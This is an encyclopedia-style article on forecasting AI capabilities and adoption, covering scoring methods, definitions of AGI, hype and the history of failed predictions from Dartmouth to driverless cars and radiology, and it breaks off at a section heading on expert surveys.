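# Forecasts of AI capabilities and adoption to 2027, and how hype compares with measured progress

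## What an AI forecast states and how it is scored

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and what effects will follow. Researchers have made such predictions since the field began in the 1950s, but mostly in terms too vague to mark right or wrong. Since about 2020, many predictions have been more exact. A forecast in the strict sense gives a date, a quantity or a probability, so that somebody can check it later. "Half of all US hospitals will use AI to read X-rays by the end of 2027" is a forecast in this sense, while "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to qualify.

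### Capability, use and effect

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, divide what people predict about AI into three stages. Capability begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when that ability reaches widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human authors checked and revised it.)

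One capability forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the US public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 its organisers asked for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel also forecast AI's effect on society. Experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI in 2040 would rank as a "technology of the century", on a level with electricity. A deployment forecast might predict how many people will use a product such as ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

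The stages can be far apart. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI. But an AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

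### Resolution criteria and the meaning of AGI

A forecast's resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true. "AGI by 2027" has none. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as AGI, but the date is also unclear, since "by 2027" may mean before that year begins or before it ends.

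In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and researchers have no generally accepted test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already qualified as AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. If they are right, the forecast "AGI by 2027" came true years ago. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts their view with that of Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn, a standard by which the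 forecast is still open.

Hanna and Bender (2025) conclude in *The Myth of AGI* that the term refers to no particular technology and that its definitions mostly suit the companies and people who use them. They cite OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". Their objection is fair when a forecaster uses the term alone, but weaker when the forecaster fully defines the threshold. The table shows three attempts to do so, one from LEAP and two from a series of surveys of AI researchers, as worded in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

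| | AGI in LEAP | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Every task | Every occupation |
| Human standard | A professional at the 90th percentile, at 2025 performance | Human workers | Human workers |
| Cost | At most five times that of equivalent human labour | Lower than human workers | Lower than human workers |
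| What must exist | A commercially available system | Feasibility, not adoption | Feasibility, not adoption |
| Who decides | More than half of LEAP's panelists agree | Nobody named | Nobody named |

These three definitions cannot simply be ranked by difficulty. A system that did all office work superbly but could not wire a house might pass LEAP's test and fail the other two. A machine slightly better and cheaper than ordinary workers at everything would count as high-level machine intelligence, but could fall short of LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. LEAP also specifies that its panel decides by vote whether its definition has been met, so the result depends on how the panelists read the definition. The institute's own post words the definition in more than one way, with a footnote that describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

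In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which is defined by tasks, and in 2116 for full automation of labor, which is defined by occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the two milestones look nearly equivalent. Respondents may have answered differently after thinking through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, or may have pictured actual adoption, which the survey's wording expressly excludes. Sarma and colleagues also include adoption when they write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

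Labels can also mislead. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey, uses the same abbreviation, HLMI, for *human*-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that beat the median paid human at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. A reader who compares "HLMI dates" across surveys may be comparing different events.

### Median and modal dates

Even with the event fixed, "when do you expect it?" has more than one honest answer. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster spreads her probability for some milestone like this:

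| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 23% |
| Running total | 10% | 30% | 45% | 57% | 77% | 100% |

Her modal date, the single most likely year, is 2028. Her median date, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50 percent, is 2030. She gives a 70 percent chance that the milestone will not have happened by the end of 2028, so a newspaper that reported "expert predicts 2028" would misrepresent her forecast.

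Technology forecasts often have this lopsided shape because a development can come only a little sooner than expected but much later. The effect grows when a prediction depends on several steps in sequence. For example, suppose each of three steps has a 50 percent chance of taking one year, a 25 percent chance of taking two and a 25 percent chance of taking four. If every step takes its most likely time, the sequence ends after three years, but the chance of finishing that fast is only one in eight, and the median is six years. Scenario writers face this problem whenever they choose the most likely next event at each turn. In *AI 2027*, a scenario they published with colleagues in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland described its AGI date as something like their mode and said that their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035.

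The conditions attached to a median also matter. LEAP's experts gave a median AGI date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the probability of that at 80 percent. Someone who held both views would not reach a 50 percent overall probability of AGI until after 2050.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The Brier score is the usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast once the outcome is known. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI systems' forecasting ability, also uses it. The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose Ana gave an event a 10 percent chance, Ben gave it 40 percent, and it happened. Ana scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. Both would have done better by saying 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. If the event had not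 happened, Ana would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.16.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster minimizes her expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q but states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q.

Ben's better score does not show that he is the better forecaster. If events of this kind happen less than a quarter of the time, Ana's 10 percent will score better than Ben's 40 over many such events. Comparing the two forecasters takes many questions, which also make it possible to check their calibration. If Ana is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events to which she gave 10 percent should have happened. But calibration alone does not show much skill. If 30 percent of a tournament's questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 30 percent to all of them is perfectly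 calibrated without separating likely events from unlikely ones. That forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21, and a forecaster who can tell these events apart can do better.

Real forecasts also need numbers before they can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a 2022 contest among 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on the tournament's head-to-head score, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Given the variation between questions, the 0.26-point lead is too small to show which group was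 really ahead.

### Five ways of producing a forecast

In a survey, researchers ask many specialists for dates or probabilities and combine the answers. Tournaments and prediction markets, on platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, collect forecasts from volunteers and reward accuracy with points or money. Forecasters also use models based on computing power to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, often by comparison with the brain, and to project when developers will have that much. Extrapolation extends the past trend in a quantity that groups such as Epoch AI and METR measure regularly, for instance the length of tasks AI can complete. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, not necessarily the one its author considers most likely.

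A forecast depends on the method used as well as the evidence. Forecasting platforms need questions that can be settled clearly, so they define AGI as a list of checkable feats, and this narrower definition is easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes market dates for AGI earlier than survey dates. Extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a stall.

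### Hype, and forecasts that are too slow

Academic definitions of hype involve exaggeration but differ on what is exaggerated. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts Placani's phrase, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", which concerns what systems do now. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats hype as over-promising about the future, with rising expectations that often end in disappointment. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) has the definition that is easiest to apply, which counts as hype any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. The paper defines empirical support as reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment and are precisely described.

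Hype is a public claim about AI that is more confident, or sets an earlier date, than the evidence at the time supported. Forecasts can't be tested by experiment when they are made, so checking one for hype requires its exact words, its date and the evidence then available. The outcome doesn't affect the judgment. A promoter who calls an event certain on thin evidence has hyped it even if it later happens, whereas a careful forecaster who gave the same event a 10 percent chance has not.

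Forecasts can also err by being too slow. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems within 27 years. Examples include the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar award each. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). An unreleased model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it, according to the AGI Society. The proof came about three years after the survey, far earlier than the even-odds date, but it does not refute the forecast, which left some room for early dates. LEAP's experts were deeply divided on a similar question in 2025.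 A quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. If the proof counts under LEAP's rules, an 81 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a 30 percent forecast gets 0.49.

### Why the field is hard to validate

The RAND review gives several reasons why even careful scoring leaves much unsettled. The most obvious is that few forecasts have been resolved on the question people care about most, when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues, writing before the claims made for Astra, treat AGI as not yet achieved, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. They cite an earlier analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival, in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Skill at forecasting well-specified, short-term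 questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones.

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems, also become less useful as models improve. When researchers introduced MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 43 percent of it correctly, against roughly 90 percent for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent. Later models scored in the high 80s, so close together that the test barely distinguished them. Some of the gain may have come from models having seen the questions in training. In one experiment, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57 percent of the time. A forecast of a benchmark score can therefore come true even if the underlying ability has improved less than the forecaster meant to predict.

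Many forecasters and testers have a stake in the result. The firms that spend most on AI often announce the earliest dates, so their spending does not independently confirm their forecasts. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

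Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips became a timetable for the chip industry. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies feared falling behind. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talent that bring it closer, or provoke regulation that delays it. A Brier score depends only on the forecast probability and whether the event happened, so it doesn't show whether the forecast helped to cause the outcome.

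## 1956 to 2019: Early predictions, failed promises and funding collapses

Twice before 2000, AI researchers and their funders expected much more than the technology delivered, and both times the funders withdrew, leading to what researchers call an AI winter. The best-known failed predictions date from roughly 1956 to 1973, before the first winter, though later writers have misdated or shortened several of the quotations still in circulation.

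### The first predictions

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) introduced the term "artificial intelligence". In it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months on the subject at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They thought the group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The prediction has a date, but they didn't say how large an advance would fulfil it. Fifty years later, McCarthy said the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than they had thought.

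Simon and Newell (1958) made more exact predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a lecture Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about them.

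Only the chess prediction had a clear test. The music prediction was arguably close to true when Simon made it. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he told his audience that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge found the results "aesthetically interesting". Simon named no critics and set no standard for "considerable", so nobody can say in which year the prediction came true. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study of old forecasting exercises, found that many were also too vague to judge and that few gave probabilities.

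Simon admitted that working examples were "still very few". He could point to a program that found proofs in logic, one that learned to tell two letters apart, one that played fair checkers and several that played rudimentary chess. He and Newell expected the same methods to extend to much harder problems. Many of their colleagues thought a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. Looking back in 1982, *Fortune* magazine used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine.

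Others gave dates for much broader abilities. The mathematician I. J. Good, for example, forecast machines that would design better machines and set off an "explosion" of progress.

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | No agreed case by 1967 |
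| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| 1962 | Good | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

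Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his central date from 1978 to 1994, a delay of two years for each year that passed, although he did not describe exactly the same event each time.

The perceptron, a simple neural network, attracted bolder claims. A neural network is a set of connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. *The New York Times* reported in July 1958 that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In a technical report, the perceptron's inventor, Frank Rosenblatt (1961), blamed the newspapers, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and citing an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. The newspapers did exaggerate, but Rosenblatt (1958) had already claimed far more than a perceptron could do, announcing in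 his laboratory's own bulletin the imminent birth of a machine capable of "perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control".

### Misquotation and early scepticism

Simon's prediction that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" is usually dated to 1965, when he republished it, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced it to 1960. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those requiring flexible handling of rough surroundings or face-to-face service. Even when machines can do a task, it can be more efficient to leave it to people if the machines are more valuable elsewhere. Simon therefore predicted a capability by 1980 without predicting that employers would use it everywhere. Muehlhauser doubts that he had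 fully human-level AI in mind. The predicted capability did not arrive by 1980, but writers who quote the prediction as a forecast of the end of human work have changed its meaning.

Another famous prediction may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Brad Darrach, who wrote the article, was certainly careless. He called the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", and he imagined months of moon exploration by Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had shared McCarthy's view that success might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of his saying so before 1981. The 1967 prediction in the table, which is also optimistic, comes from Minsky's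 own book.

Some prominent scientists were sceptical. Shannon, one of the Dartmouth four, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the field's methods. Muehlhauser judges it largely correct, but AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented it. Muehlhauser guesses that after about forty hours of study he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he concedes that hindsight makes this hard to know. If he is right, the boldest forecasts were hype as well as mistakes, because the evidence available in the 1960s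 did not support their dates.

Nor did most computer scientists share those dates by the early 1970s. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Sotala, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, lists the answers:

| Time until adult human-level AI | Respondents |
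|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was further off than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. The comparison is rough because the survey offered only five options, and someone who expected AI in 35 years may have ticked fifty. The respondents had also had sixteen years since Dartmouth to become more cautious. Still, the 63 answers far outnumber the surviving individual predictions from before 1980, and they contradict the common story that everyone in the early field expected human-level AI within twenty years.

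### The Lighthill report and the first winter

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most university AI research, was losing confidence in the field by the early 1970s. Edinburgh's researchers wanted an expensive American computer but had achieved less than they had promised. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's opinion. Bushell (2025) notes in *Brain boxes* that the council strongly indicated what it expected him to find, so his independence is open to question. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey appeared with replies from other scientists in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

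Lighthill divided AI research into three categories. He accepted research on advanced automation, such as machines that read print, and research that used computers to study the brain. The third category, which he called building robots, lay between these two and included programs that solved puzzles or discussed coloured blocks on a table-top. He thought this middle category had achieved so little that AI might not be a coherent field. Comparing old promises with results, he found that speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies and that machine translation had achieved little despite the "enormous sums" spent on it. Yet in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000.

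Lighthill's main technical explanation for AI's disappointing results was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program must choose among ten options at each step of a problem. A solution ten steps long is one of ten billion possible sequences, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Programs that did well on small problems could therefore fail completely on slightly larger ones, so early successes were a poor guide to later progress.

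In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy answered that researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it. He thought Lighthill had missed the field's real purpose, studying how any problem-solver, human or machine, can represent knowledge and use it. But he conceded that colleagues had believed some of their general methods could handle any problem, and had published dated predictions on that basis. "Regrettably they were mistaken", he wrote, and he asked inventors of such methods to be more guarded. McCarthy himself had bet the Scottish chess master David Levy £250 that a program would beat him by 1978. Others joined the bet, and they all lost.

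Lighthill erred in the other direction. He wrote that recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He also saw poor prospects for translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable, and hundreds of millions of people later used them. His view that the 1970s were the wrong decade to start building computer tutors that could converse in ordinary language held up better because it had a time limit. His evidence supported doubts about what the methods of the time could achieve over the next few years, but it was a weak basis for judging methods that nobody had yet tried.

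Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up soon after the report, and the academic establishment lost confidence in the field for almost a decade. The cuts in the United States came separately. In 1966 a government advisory committee found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of scientific text, and the government cancelled all its funding for such projects. In a 1969 book, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not perform certain tasks, and money for neural-network research fell to almost nothing. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reduced its support for academic AI in 1973 and 1974. Historians disagree about how widespread the winter was. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, counted roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years because the promise of practical applications kept overall funding up.

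Funders overreacted when they cut neural-network research. Minsky and Papert's proofs applied to simple networks, but funders took them as evidence against the whole approach. Today's language models are neural networks, far larger and with many more layers. Forecasts also became rare after the early predictions. Only three of the individual predictions of human-level AI that later researchers collected date from between 1971 and 1992.

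### Expert systems and the second winter

Funding returned in the early 1980s for a more modest product, the expert system. This is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge of a narrow subject, usually as hundreds or thousands of "if this, then that" rules, and applies them to new cases. The first commercial success, R1, checked and completed customers' orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and another 500 in development. During the 1980s, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars a year to billions.

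In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement in these years was about profitable, narrow programs and had little to do with human-level AI. The forecasts that failed in this period were mainly about the market for AI.

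At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI Winter", the first known use of the term. Two years earlier, Patrick Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had said that researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was scarce. A laboratory that promised less than its rivals risked losing the grant, while disappointment over unmet promises came years later and affected the whole field.

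In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the main AI programming language, collapsed as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. The US government's Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new AI spending in 1988. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* headline about "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the industry. Many companies abandoned their expert systems, and the Fifth Generation project ended without reaching its original goals.

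The best expert systems worked, and R1's savings came from daily use, so sceptics who dismissed the technology altogether were also wrong. Enthusiasts overestimated how many jobs resembled R1's task of configuring computer orders. *Fortune* had warned in 1984 that the applications in which expert systems could improve on human experts were "very specialized and very few". Each new subject needed its own rules, which specialists had to supply and keep up to date. Success in one firm was therefore weak evidence of how fast the programs would spread to others.

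### The hype cycle as a theory

Two booms and two busts suggest a regular pattern. Since 1995, the consulting firm Gartner has promoted a theory of such a pattern, the hype cycle, which plots expectations of a technology over time. After an initial breakthrough, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations" and fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They then recover slowly until the technology reaches a "plateau of productivity", where many organisations use it profitably. Each year Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on the curve and estimate how long each will take to reach the plateau.

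The theory is hard to test because "expectations" has no fixed unit, and analysts place technologies on the curve by judgment. Gartner's own charts offer little support for it. Michael Mullany, an investor, compared them year by year in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Among more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then roughly followed the predicted curve. More than 50 appeared in only one year. *The Economist* did a similar analysis in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

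The hype cycle curve looks convincing partly because people remember the technologies that recovered. Even AI fits it poorly, because the curve has only one peak, while neural networks peaked around 1958, in the late 1980s and again after 2012. The hype cycle cannot be used to predict whether a technology in disrepute will recover, or when. A wave of excitement also does not mean that a collapse must follow.

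### Driverless cars

In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy wrote that AI techniques were "not nearly ready" for driving a car in an uncontrolled environment. In the 2010s several companies decided the techniques were ready and announced dates for self-driving cars.

| Company | What it predicted | Due | What ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (its car project is now Waymo) | 2012: ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars | About 2017 | Trial rides near Phoenix from 2017, with a safety driver; rides with nobody at the wheel open to the public there from October 2020 |
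| Ford | 2016: cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing services | 2021 | No such service; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| General Motors (Cruise) | 2017: large-scale service in dense cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022; California suspended its permits in 2023 and General Motors stopped funding it in 2024 |
| Tesla | 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

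Google's forecast came closest, while Tesla's was wrong under any definition of "self-driving". Members of the public rode in self-driving cars in 2017, but a person sat ready to take over. If "self-driving" means an empty driver's seat, Google's forecast was about three years too early.

The companies' first mistake was to overestimate what their cars could do. A car that handles an ordinary street correctly thousands of times must also cope with roadworks, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a pedestrian lying in the road. Cruise lost its Californian permits after one of its cars dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Such events are rare, so a good demonstration drive reveals little about how a car will handle them. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to compare driverless cars with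 American drivers, who then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars did at least as well, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Deployment then took longer than the capability alone would suggest. Waymo could run cars without drivers in one part of Arizona in 2020, but each new city required maps, testing, permits, depots and more vehicles. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Driverless taxis were by then an ordinary service in parts of those cities, so it would also have been wrong to conclude from the missed dates that the technology would never work. The great majority of Americans, however, still lived where they couldn't order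 one.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that within five years deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, would do better than the doctors who interpret medical scans. He added that it might take ten years, a qualification most later accounts leave out.

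AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, marks Hinton's forecast as missed. It cites figures from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute showing that the number of US radiologists rose 17.3 percent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The institute expects the supply to grow by another 25.7 percent by 2055, with a shortage persisting throughout. Radiologists in the United States train for at least five years after medical school, so hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have been short of new specialists from about 2021.

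However, the number of radiologists does not show whether Hinton's forecast was right, because he was predicting what AI would be able to do. His advice about training was a conclusion he drew from that forecast. AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as met only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, which tests deployment. Software could in principle read scans better than radiologists while their number grew, because hospitals order more scans every year and radiologists also advise colleagues, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the results.

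The best evidence on capability came ten years after Hinton spoke, from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in Europe. In the other, AI software scored each scan for risk, and one or two radiologists read it depending on the score. Screening with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed, were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

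This is strong evidence that AI improves one common kind of scan reading, and it suggests that a screening programme could run with fewer radiologist hours. It does not show that AI alone beats a radiologist, since a human read every scan in both groups. Breast screening is also only a small part of radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. Under that narrower claim, he was right about the direction but expected the capability too soon. His larger mistake was about deployment, because he treated image analysis as a radiologist's whole job.

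### Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions

Individual cases may be unrepresentative. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had collected from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

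Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the year the forecaster had given with 50 percent probability, or the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. This required some judgment. "In about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the second can be read as a range, and its midpoint is only 50 years away.

The paper then tested two popular theories. One holds that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of it, so the theory failed. The other theory is that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, near enough to attract interest but too distant to embarrass them soon. The data fit this theory better. Of 62 predictions attributed to experts, 21 placed AI 16 to 25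 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. The paper called the clustering among experts "weak evidence", but concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

The comparison with non-experts is based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the published spreadsheet has no column separating experts from others. The authors seem to have used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and read "expert authority" as meaning that the forecaster was an expert. The counts match exactly, at 62 and 33, and both authors accept the correction. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appear on both sides of the comparison. These data don't support the finding that experts and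 non-experts predict alike, which the RAND review of 2026 still cites.

Armstrong later sorted the forecasters by field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers, 47 percent among futurists and 13 percent among everyone else. The tendency to say "about twenty years" is therefore strongest among those most committed to the goal, though the numbers in each group are small. According to AI Impacts (2015), which cleaned and reinterpreted the data, predictions made before 2000 look about as far ahead as those made after. This fits a date that keeps receding, but it is only a limited test because most of the predictions come from a single twenty-year period.

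A more serious weakness is that the collection is a skewed sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 individual forecasts in one version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The institute that commissioned the search had ties to the second and third sources. People who expect nothing dramatic for a century are also likely to be missing, because they have little reason to publish a forecast and few journalists would report it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined a handful of prominent cases, including the Dartmouth proposal, and again found experts overconfident, but famous predictions are an even more selective sample.

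Asking a defined group of researchers for their predicted dates avoids some of this selection. AI Impacts compared seven surveys and interview series with public statements by similar kinds of people. About half of the seven gave later median dates than the public statements, and the rest roughly agreed with them. AI Impacts put the typical difference at around a decade.

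## 2016 to 2024: Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

From 2016 to 2024, surveys and forecasting tournaments produced AI forecasts specific enough to check. Most of the forecasts about language and mathematics predicted slower progress than occurred. Survey results also depend on who replies and how the organisers word the questions, even when the survey covers a defined group.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

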